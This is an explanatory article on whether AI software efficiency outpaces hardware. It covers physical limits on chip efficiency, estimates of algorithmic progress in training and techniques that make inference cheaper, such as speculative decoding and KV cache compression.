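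Smaller formats also need algorithms that can work with them. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so rounding errors are large, and a few unusually big numbers can force all the others into a handful of values. Dally's remedies include capping extreme values at a carefully chosen limit and giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. Spacing the values logarithmically also reduces the worst rounding error of a 4-bit format from 33% to 9%. According to Epoch AI, new number formats have taken three to four years to come into widespread use.

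Ibarra and colleagues explain that few developers adopted Nvidia's original version of sparsity because they would have had to remove half of a model's parameters and retrain it. Rubin can instead, without retraining, drop half of the intermediate values while the model runs, but Nvidia has published no data on how this affects accuracy. The doubled speed on the data sheet becomes a real gain only if somebody finds a way to use it. By the same reasoning, much of the 32-fold gain that Dally credits to number formats is due to algorithms as well as hardware.

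In 2024, Dally forecast that algorithms would contribute at least as much as hardware to future progress. He expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement, and a 10- to 100-fold gain from more efficient, specialised models.

### How far physics allows efficiency to rise

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat:

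minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Ordinary circuits erase bits all the time. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, so the circuit has lost the information about which one it was.

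Today's chips are very far from this bound. At its rated speed and power, the H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, which would be enough to erase 240 million bits at Landauer's minimum. But a real operation has to erase many bits, store them reliably and send signals along wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional transistors could go once these costs are included:

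energy per operation = Q × N + C × L × N × V²

The first term is the energy of switching transistors, where Q is the heat from one switch and N is the number of switches per operation. The second is the energy of charging wires, where C is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire and V the voltage. Each switch charges about one wire. The team allowed 30 to 3,000 switches per operation, average wire lengths of 12.5 to 190 nanometres and voltages of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. It set Q between about ten and a few hundred times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that stored a bit with less energy would make too many errors.

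Drawing random values from these ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The team assumed that energy grows with the square of the number of bits, which makes the limit for 16-bit operations about 200 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation around that estimate spans about 40 to 1,000 times.

Heat limits a chip's power per unit of area, so a limit on efficiency also limits performance per area. Two hundred times the efficiency would allow about 200 times the performance in the same area at the same power. A tenfold gain therefore seems well within physical limits, and the commenter's premise about silicon can rest only on how long the gain would take. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency, at which a tenfold gain takes nine years and a 200-fold gain about 21. By Nvidia's ratings, Rubin does 2.7 times as many 8-bit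 operations per joule as the H100 did four years earlier, which is close to that pace, but only 1.2 times as many 16-bit operations.

Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computers from their estimate because these would require a substantial redesign of today's chips. A reversible computer never discards information, so its inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* explains that such a machine could avoid Landauer's cost. The estimate also excludes analog computing and chips that calculate inside their memory.

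### Growth from buying more chips

Meanwhile, the AI industry has increased its computing power mostly by buying more hardware. The growth rates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, except for performance per chip, which comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025).

| Trend | Growth per year | Time to a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5 times | 1.4 years |
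| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times | 2.5 years |
| 16-bit performance per chip in leading AI supercomputers | 1.6 times | 4.9 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49 times | 5.8 years |

A developer who needs ten times the computation can get it by spending more, without waiting for chips ten times as good. Epoch AI finds that the cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year. Multiplied by the 1.49-fold annual gain in performance per dollar, that comes to 5.2, almost exactly the yearly growth in training computation. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth. A tenfold better algorithm would have the same effect as ten times the computation, without the extra spending.

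Electricity use is growing in much the same way. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity of a single site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024 (2.3-fold growth a year). Epoch AI also found that the record computing capacity doubled every seven months over about the same period (3.3-fold growth a year). Computing capacity per watt therefore rose only about 1.4-fold a year. The largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s.

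These capacity figures count peak 8-bit operations, so they miss the gains from memory and links. Epoch AI's *AI chips* lists a new index that includes both. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Better-balanced systems account for the difference, a factor of almost 1.8.

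Sales are growing more slowly than in 2023, when the computing power added each quarter was increasing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips. Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

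## Gains in training: how they are measured and where they came from

A training method that reaches the same loss with a tenth of the computation has a compute-equivalent gain of ten. A single number is enough only if the gain is the same in small and large training runs, and often it is not. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, therefore define the gain as a function, f(C). If a developer trains a model with the old method and computation C, the new method can match that model with

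C / f(C)

The table shows two hypothetical methods. One always gives a tenfold gain, and the other gives a gain equal to the cube root of C.

| Computation with the old method | Needed with a constant gain | Needed with a scale-dependent gain | Size of the scale-dependent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |

Suppose one new training method gives a constant tenfold gain in efficiency, while the gain from another grows with scale. A laboratory that compared them only with a 1,000-unit run of the old method would think them equally good, because each would match that run with 100 units. Effective compute is the amount the old method would need for the same result. With 10,000 units, a developer has an effective compute of 100,000 with the constant gain and a million with the scale-dependent one. With only one unit, the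 scale-dependent method gives no gain over the old one.

Scale dependence can also make algorithms appear to improve when they have not. Suppose a developer adopts the scale-dependent method and raises spending from 100 units to 10,000 over several years. The gain over the old method grows from tenfold to a hundredfold, although nobody has changed the new method. Researchers who compare each year's model with the old method will record another tenfold improvement in algorithms, while those who compare it with the first model trained with the new method will record none.

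Even at one scale, the measured gain depends on the constraints placed on the old method. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) tests a transformer that reuses the computation from the previous token, which increases training compute by 25%. The new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 1.10 over an ordinary transformer of the same size, but the advantage roughly disappears if the extra 25% is used to train a larger ordinary transformer instead.

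### From 44-fold in vision to 22,000-fold in language

The most direct way to measure progress is to retrain old and new designs and count the operations. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the images in a standard test. Hernandez and Brown trained later designs to the same accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less computation, because it made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. They estimated that Moore's law made hardware 11 times as efficient over the same seven years.

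Small choices affected this result. AlexNet's designers trained it for 90 passes, but it had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If they had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. For the newer models, Hernandez and Brown also changed how quickly the training steps shrank, which often raised the measured efficiency two- to fourfold.

The cost of training can fall much faster than the number of operations it requires. Entrants in the DawnBench competition cut the cost of training another image classifier from $2,323 to $12.60 in less than a year, a 184-fold drop. Hernandez and Brown found that the operations needed to reach that level of accuracy fell only tenfold. Cheaper cloud computing and better use of the chips help explain the difference.

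For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used published results instead of retraining. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that other researchers, or they themselves, had tested on the same collections of text. To these they fitted a scaling law with two extra factors for the passage of time:

loss = A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

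N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and t the number of years since a starting date. The constants A, B, α and β describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. Each year of progress multiplies the effectiveness of each parameter by g and of each token by h. Training computation is roughly proportional to N times D, so effective compute is multiplied by g times h each year, even without more chips.

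The fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year. At that rate, the gain from 2014 to 2023 would be about 22,000-fold, a figure later writers have often repeated. But Ho and colleagues called this extrapolation naive, and no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold. They also could not separate the effects of better algorithms and better training data, because both let a model reach the same loss with fewer tokens.

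Even on these figures, hardware spending contributed more than better algorithms. Actual training computation grew about a millionfold over the same period, accounting for 58% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. By a second method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60–95% of the gains and algorithms for 5–40%.

### An objection to the statistics

The formula assumes that all laboratories are equally efficient in a given year, but some have better methods than others, and a laboratory's methods may affect how much data and computation it chooses to use. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) raises this as a serious objection.

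Consider only the part of the formula that deals with data. Taking logarithms gives

ln loss = constant − β × ln D − b × t

Here β is the benefit of more data and b is the benefit of another year of progress. Dividing b by β converts a year of progress into an equivalent amount of data. If the fitted β is too small, progress will look faster than it was.

That could happen if laboratories with good methods tend to use less data because they can lead the market without more. Those with more data would then have worse methods, so the extra data would seem to help less than it does. The opposite bias is also possible. If the companies with the largest datasets also have the best engineers, the fit would attribute some of the benefit of good methods to data and understate progress.

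Whitfill simulated both cases with a true rate of 45% a year. The fitted rate was 16.5% when good methods tended to go with large datasets (a correlation of 0.5) and 93% when the correlation was reversed. The exact sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the growth rate is overstated. Experiments in which researchers vary the data but keep the method fixed put β at about 0.37, while Ho and colleagues found about 0.04. Whitfill concludes that, on a first pass, the rate could be about nine times too high. If that applied to a full threefold yearly gain, true progress would be 13% a year, and a tenfold gain would take 19 years instead of two. Ho's team attributed its low value to the size of the models in its dataset, and Whitfill accepts that the studies could differ for many other reasons. The objection therefore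 greatly widens the range of plausible rates but does not establish a new estimate.

### Tenfold a year, give or take

In February 2026 Ho, writing for Epoch AI, called Whitfill's point potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho's best guess nevertheless rose to about ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The estimate covers all software progress, including better data and the training that follows pretraining.

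Most of the evidence comes from comparing when models first reached a given test score and how much computation each had used. Four studies from 2024 and 2025 had central estimates of the gain between 3 and about 20 times a year, all with wide margins. Such comparisons can be badly wrong when they include few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used roughly a fifth of the computation. At that pace, the gain over a year would be 5¹², or about 244 million times.

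A simpler comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. From this, Epoch AI calculates an improvement of 2 to 5 times a year. But OpenAI may have trained the newer model specifically for such tests, in which case its score would overstate its usefulness elsewhere.

Ho also points out that the best guess, tenfold yearly progress, looks strange when applied to actual designs. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's training would be about a million times as efficient. Yet both are transformers, and the differences between them do not obviously add up to a gain anywhere near that large.

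### Small changes and two large ones

Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the total by running experiments. They began with ablations, replacing one part of a modern design with its older counterpart and measuring how much more computation was needed to reach the same loss. They tested a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization (keeping numbers in a suitable range) before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
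| AdamW, a newer rule for adjusting parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encodings, a newer way to mark each token's position | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer function inside the network | 1.17 |
| Newer schedules for the size of training steps | under 1.05 |

None of these doubles efficiency, and their gains do not simply multiply. Gundlach's team built a "retro" transformer with four older components in place of the modern ones. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 3.55-fold improvement, but the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the retro one. Compared with an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

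The team explains this with an analogy to cars. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than the original Model T, because the old engine does not suit the other parts. Someone who tested each part by swapping in the old version would therefore credit the modern engine with too much of the improvement. The same problem affects any attempt to add up the gains from published innovations.

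*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly small total gain, up to 3.5-fold, from three widely used improvements tested together. One of the three, FlashAttention, saves time by moving less data, not by reducing the number of operations, so the 3.5 figure may overstate the arithmetic saved.

Gundlach's team found larger gains when it varied the size of the models. An LSTM reads text one token at a time, keeping a running summary, while a transformer can process all the tokens in a training text at once. The team trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million. It then subtracted 1.9 from every loss, its estimate of the loss that would remain for any model because text is partly unpredictable. Ten times the computation cut the remaining loss by 19% for a transformer but only 14% for an LSTM, so the gap between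 them widened with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation to match the weakest transformers in the comparison and 29 times as much to match better ones. The retro transformer improved with scale almost as fast as the modern one, which suggests that its older parts increase the computation needed by about the same factor at every size.

Published results on machine translation also point to a large gain from the transformer. Sanderson and colleagues compared models of similar quality reported in "Attention Is All You Need", the paper that introduced the transformer. For English to German, training took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for an ensemble of older models and 3.3 × 10¹⁸ for the smaller transformer, a 23-fold gain. For English to French, training took 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for an ensemble of older models and 2.3 × 10¹⁹ for a larger transformer, a 52-fold gain. Ho's estimate from a statistical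 model was only 7.2-fold, but its confidence interval ran from 3.3 to 45.7.

The second large gain came from training models on more text relative to their size, a correction that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. Researchers often call this the Chinchilla rebalancing, after the model the team trained to demonstrate it. Gundlach's team used published scaling laws to calculate how much computation a developer would have wasted by following the 2020 recommendation from Kaplan's team. Their formula gives a gain of 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and about 18 at 10²⁴. The mistake wasted little computation in small runs, which helps explain why it went uncorrected for two years. The calculation assumes that developers had followed the 2020 advice, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

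### How far the extrapolation reaches

To compare their results with the 22,000-fold estimate, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Chinchilla rebalancing | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else, including an estimated twofold gain from mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
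| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. These figures come from the revised version of the paper. In their abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 and attributed close to 90% of it to scale-dependent changes.

The total rests on a long extrapolation. The team fitted its curves to runs from 10¹⁶ FLOP upward, and according to Epoch AI its largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷. The 2023 budget is more than 100,000 times as large, so small errors in the slopes can change the total greatly. When the team made the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes accounted for most of the total in every case, so that conclusion is more reliable than the total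 itself.

The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how best to scale up transformers, and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. With better settings, LSTMs might improve faster with scale, which would shrink the transformer's advantage.

Even so, the experiments provide a plausible answer to the puzzle of GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Much of the measured progress may have come from using the same few ideas in ever larger training runs. The efficiency of successive transformers with a mixture of experts appears to grow by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs as their training budgets increase. Their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at a factor of two, because the team assumes a constant gain from using a mixture of experts.

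Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* questions that last assumption. It cites two studies in which the gain from mixture of experts rose with scale. One found a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. The essay also calculates, from an earlier version of Gundlach's results, that if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the overall gain between 2017 and 2025 would have been 155-fold instead of 21,400-fold. Nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to transformers.

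Whether algorithms have outpaced silicon therefore depends heavily on the scale of the training run. Gundlach's team estimates that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold in a decade. Moore's law, at one doubling every two years, would give a 32-fold gain over the same period. Only developers with large budgets saw algorithms improve much faster than that.

### Data against models

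Gundlach's team kept the training data fixed, so its experiments could not measure the contribution of better data. Other work puts that gain at up to threefold, but the team considered the estimates too uncertain to include in its total, which falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. Fogelson, a co-author, has stressed that the paper does not claim that data must account for the gap.

In September 2026 two researchers published an experiment that tested data and models together. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published recipe for building and training a model, and one public collection of text. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The collections ranged from OpenWebText, made of pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, made of pages that a trained classifier selected as useful from a much larger web crawl.

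The pair trained new models from combinations of these recipes and collections, with budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. They could not compare them by loss, because a model's loss depends on how closely its training text resembles the test text. For each combination they looked for the best balance between model size and amount of text, and they gave every model the same vocabulary.

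At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data brought a 12.0-fold gain, or 1.51 times a year, and six years of better models brought a 3.7-fold gain, or 1.24 times a year. Multiplied together, these come to 44-fold, or almost 1.9 times a year. But when the researchers directly compared the 2019 model trained on 2019 data with the 2025 model trained on 2025 data, they measured only 1.57 times a year, or 15-fold over six years, so here, too, the separate gains multiplied to more than the combined gain.

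The result is consistent with the large role that Gundlach and colleagues give to the transformer. GPT-2 was already a transformer, so the most important design change came before the experiment began. The experiment also could not measure the gain from the Chinchilla rebalancing, because the researchers found the best model size for every recipe. With those two changes excluded, both studies find that later changes to the model brought only modest savings at small scale.

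The measured gain from data depends heavily on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes computer code, patents and legal opinions, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers say this is because such material helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. A programming test might have reversed the order, and a collection of educational web pages may look especially good on school-like questions.

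Careful data selection may also matter less for large models. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits greatly from selection. Forethought cites research in which filtering the data helped when computation was limited but became counterproductive with enough of it. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer using a huge amount of computation would have to train on the same pages many times. The largest run in the experiment used 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 59,000 times less than Chinchilla.

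An independent estimate from a complete training run gives a similar division. Nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73 in training costs, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, suggests how this 600-fold fall might break down:

- Cheaper hardware contributed a factor of 6.
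- Better learning algorithms contributed a factor of 5.
- Code that makes fuller use of the chips contributed a factor of 2.5.
- Better data contributed a factor of 8.

These are informed guesses, chosen to be consistent with the total. But a factor of 5 over seven years is a factor of 1.26 a year, close to the 1.24 that the September experiment measured for models.

The same essay argues that faster estimates often count a gain twice. In January 2025 Amodei guessed that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year, which would come to 16,000-fold over seven years. Suppose a company's training programs use 60% of what its chips can do. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and use falls to 40%. Its engineers then bring use back to 60% with better software. This is a 1.5-fold gain, but anyone who has already counted the new chips at 60% use would be counting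 it twice if they added it.

### Methods that make larger models possible

The paper on the September experiment warned against concluding that work on models had mattered little. It argued that the main benefit of this work was to let developers use far more computation, which FLOP savings at small scale do not measure.

Training can fail in ways that become more common as models grow. Across many layers, the gradients, which the program uses to adjust each parameter, can grow so large that they wreck the model or shrink so much that it stops learning. Better placement of normalization and better starting values help prevent this. These changes may add almost nothing to a small run that would have succeeded anyway, but a large run may not produce a working model without them. The researchers ran into instability even at their modest scale, when they used their version of GPT-3's recipe on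 the Pile.

Memory presents a similar obstacle. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a summary of the work with Sanderson's team, Josephson (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. When researchers introduced it in 2019, they tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare, so it seemed to offer little. Josephson's table of gains lists its effect on training as a factor of one, meaning no gain. Developers later adopted it for large models because those models were running out of memory.

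This reply convincingly explains why laboratories valued such work, but it supports the Hacker News commenter's argument less than it may seem to. That argument depends on discoveries that would let developers reach today's results with a tenth of today's chips. A method that makes a run of 10²⁵ FLOP possible only brings better models to developers who can pay for that run.

### Distillation and the price of data

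One technique, distillation, cuts the computation needed for training by a factor of ten or more in a single step. A developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the computation used for the original, a reduction of more than 30-fold.

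Distillation saves computation for whoever trains the student model, but that saving excludes the computation used to train the teacher. DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT, and training both took 103% of the computation that BERT took alone. Researchers usually count only the student's training, so their estimates of software progress may include gains that depended on someone else's much larger training run.

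Distillation is also better for catching up than for moving ahead. A developer whose best model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train can use it to train a copy with less compute, but cannot expect to get a much better model by spending another 10²⁵ FLOP on a student. A gain in effective compute normally lets a developer either match an existing model with less compute or train a better one with the same amount, but Epoch AI notes that distillation offers only the first option. A competitor can therefore use it to catch up with less compute than the leader used.

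Synthetic data, text that one model writes to train another, works in much the same way. A teacher model can produce clear explanations and worked solutions in larger quantities than the web offers. Epoch AI considers distillation and synthetic data the best argument that most software progress comes from data, but notes that some studies tried to exclude both and still found very fast progress.

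Gains from data also differ from the commenter's picture of a new algorithm because they can be expensive to copy. A better formula can spread through a published paper, but a company has to collect, filter or buy better data. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Better data may also run short, since most of the collections in the September experiment were selected from the same web crawl, and developers can select its best pages only so many times. The experiment did not test whether synthetic data can replace those pages.

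### Years to a tenfold gain in training

The time to a tenfold gain, in years, is ln 10 divided by the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. The estimates in the table differ in what they count, so different values do not necessarily conflict.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2026 guess, all software progress | 10 times (2 to 50) | 1 (3.3 to 0.6) |
| Ho and colleagues, language models to 2023 | about 3 times | 2.1 |
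| Gundlach and colleagues, with growing training budgets | 2.1 times | 3.1 |
| September 2026 experiment, gains from data and models multiplied | 1.9 times | 3.6 |
| The same experiment, data and models measured together | 1.57 times | 5.1 |
| The same experiment, data alone | 1.51 times | 5.6 |
| The same experiment, models alone | 1.24 times | 10.7 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 4.3 |

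All of these rates are faster than better chip manufacturing alone, which would take about two decades to deliver a tenfold gain in performance per area. The gap is much smaller when measured against what buyers get, because AI chips have recently delivered ten times the performance per dollar in about six years. Software as a whole has probably improved faster than that, but changes to the model alone, the closest match to what the commenter called "algorithms", produced slower gains in the one experiment that isolated them. The commenter was right that software can improve faster than silicon, but much of its lead seems to have come from better data and larger training runs.

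The low figures come from small models and may not hold today. Neither decomposition covers reinforcement learning, and neither reaches 2026, when OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster. Reinforcement learning helped produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that the early ones improved performance on difficult science and mathematics questions about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation would. That gain took far less than ten years, but as Gundlach and colleagues point out, it substantially raised the cost of each answer.

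## Algorithms that make inference cheaper

Many algorithms make inference cheaper by reducing the data that chips must fetch from memory, even though they save little or no arithmetic. This works because memory usually limits how fast a language model can generate text.

### Why memory limits the speed of writing

A model handles a request in two stages. During prefill it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel. During decoding it writes the answer one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

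In every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token. It uses the key to calculate how relevant the token is to each later token, and the value holds the information that later tokens can take from it. Keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the system stores them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. To generate each new token, the chips must read the parameters that the token uses and the entire cache for that text.

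Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for a worked example. Kimi K2.6, an openly available Chinese model, has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the whole model takes 500 gigabytes. A GB200 NVL72 rack can read 576 terabytes per second from its memory. The cache for 8,500 tokens takes about 280 megabytes.

When serving a single user, the rack reads 16 gigabytes of parameters and 0.28 gigabytes of cache for every token. Reading this data takes 28 microseconds at the rated speed, while the arithmetic takes 0.3 to 0.5 microseconds by Epoch AI's estimates. The arithmetic units would therefore be idle about 98% of the time.

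Serving many users together spreads the cost of reading the parameters:

time per step = (parameters read + users × cache per user) / memory bandwidth

Each step produces one token for every user.

| Users | Tokens of text per user | Parameters read | Cache read | Time per step | Time per token written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,500 | 16 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.03 ms | 28 µs |
| 200 | 8,500 | 500 GB | 56 GB | 0.97 ms | 4.8 µs |
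| 800 | 8,500 | 500 GB | 222 GB | 1.25 ms | 1.6 µs |
| 800 | 128,500 | 500 GB | 3,360 GB | 6.7 ms | 8.4 µs |

Users can share the parameters, but each has a separate cache. Most of the memory traffic comes from the parameters when texts are short, but nearly all of it comes from the cache when many users have long texts.

Real systems are slower. When Epoch AI compared its formulas with 111 test runs, the formulas fit best if they assumed that chips achieved only 30% of their rated memory bandwidth and lost 5 milliseconds per step to communication and other overhead. For a single user, this overhead is so much larger than 28 microseconds that halving memory traffic would make almost no difference.

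Prefill is different because the chips read the parameters once for the whole prompt. An 8,000-token prompt needs about a millisecond of arithmetic on the same rack, so arithmetic limits the speed. A method that helps one stage may therefore not help the other.

### FlashAttention

During prefill, attention compares each token with all the earlier ones. A simple program writes the resulting table of scores to main memory and then reads it back to finish the calculation. Each layer runs many copies of attention, called heads, side by side. For 8,000 tokens, the full table for each head has 64 million entries. If the head represents each token with 128 numbers, its inputs and output total only about four million numbers.

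Tri Dao and colleagues introduced FlashAttention in 2022 to avoid moving the table of attention scores. Their program divides the calculation into blocks small enough for the chip's fast internal memory. After each block it updates a running result and a running total of the scores, so it never stores the whole table. The output is the same except for tiny rounding differences. Dao's team trained GPT-2 up to three times as fast this way.

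The method helps training and prefill more than decoding. During decoding, each new token adds only one row of scores, so there is no large table to avoid, and the chips still have to read the cache.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. Checking several tokens takes only slightly longer than generating one, because the chips read the parameters only once and have arithmetic capacity to spare.

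The large model's output keeps exactly the same probabilities. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DSpark*, give the rule for accepting a drafted token:

probability of acceptance = min(1, large model's probability / small model's probability)

Suppose the large model gives token A a probability of 60% and token B 40%, while the small model gives them 80% and 20%. The small model drafts A too often, so the system accepts only three quarters of those drafts, which gives A the correct 60% (0.8 × 0.75). It accepts B whenever the small model drafts it, which is 20% of the time. In the remaining 20% of cases, it rejects A and writes B instead, bringing B to 40%. Any one answer may differ from what the large model would have written alone, but over many answers the frequencies are identical.

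Rejecting a drafted token also discards every token after it, so the gain depends on how predictable the text is. Cheng and colleagues tested DSpark, DeepSeek's drafting system, using seven-token drafts on a 4-billion-parameter model. Each check produced an average of 5.6 tokens in mathematics, 5.1 in code and 3.5 in chat. In DeepSeek's live service, DSpark made output 60–85% faster for each user of the V4-Flash model than an older form of speculative decoding, at the same total throughput. Because the older method was already speculative, the gain over generating one token at a time should be larger.

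Bad drafts do little harm on a quiet system, but on a busy one they use capacity that could serve other people. In the chat tests, the large model accepted only 45.7% of the drafted tokens when it checked every draft in full. DSpark therefore estimates each token's chance of acceptance and checks fewer tokens as the load rises. Epoch AI estimates that the best current methods speed up decoding about threefold but whole requests only 1.6- to 2-fold, because drafting does not speed up prefill.

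### Mixture of experts

Kimi K2.6 uses about 3% of its parameters for each token. The arithmetic for those parameters takes about 64 billion operations. A dense model of the same size, which uses all its parameters for every token, would need 2 trillion. The saving in memory traffic is less reliable. Different tokens use different experts (groups of parameters), so with 200 users the rack has to read nearly all of the parameters at every step. It also needs enough memory to hold them all.

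The 31-fold saving in arithmetic overstates the gain, because a dense model with a trillion parameters would probably perform better. Prices allow a fairer comparison. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions. Mixture-of-experts models were mostly the cheapest for high scores, and dense models were the cheapest for low ones. But the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain part of their advantage.

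DeepSeek has since further reduced the number of parameters used to process prompts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model with 552 billion parameters in its main network. It uses 16 billion of them for each token it writes and 8 billion for each token it reads. Most prompt tokens pass through only the lower 20 of its 40 layers, whose output also supplies the long-range cache for the upper 20. This nearly halves the computation needed to process the prompt (prefill), a large reduction for agents, which read far more text than they write.

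### Compressing the KV cache

The size of the cache is a product of four factors:

cache per token = layers that store a cache × entries per token × numbers per entry × bytes per number

In ordinary attention, every head stores its own key and value for each token. With 64 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, every layer stores 64 × 128 × 2, or 16,384, numbers per token. Some earlier designs let several heads share keys and values, but according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), they performed worse than ordinary attention.

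DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention instead stores one short list of numbers per token, from which every head can derive its own keys and values. A list of 512 numbers would make the cache in this example 32 times smaller. The model learns to work with the compressed list during training, so its output differs from that of ordinary attention, but according to the review, the compressed method performs better.

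This compression requires extra arithmetic. Rebuilding all the keys and values at every step would be wasteful, so the heads work directly with the compressed list, which is longer than a single key. Epoch AI estimates that attention therefore needs three to four times as much arithmetic during decoding. The extra arithmetic is worthwhile as long as the arithmetic units would otherwise be idle while data loads.

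DeepSeek then reduced the other factors. Its V4 models combine the cache entries of several neighbouring tokens into one. V4.1-Flash also lets groups of layers share a cache and stores most of it in about 4 bits per number. These savings multiply because each reduces a different factor. The model's long-range cache takes up 890 bytes per token, 437 times less than in the first DeepSeek model. For a text of 128,000 tokens, that is about 0.11 gigabytes instead of 50. The model also keeps a separate cache for the most recent tokens, but its size does not grow with the length of the text.

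### Sparse and linear attention

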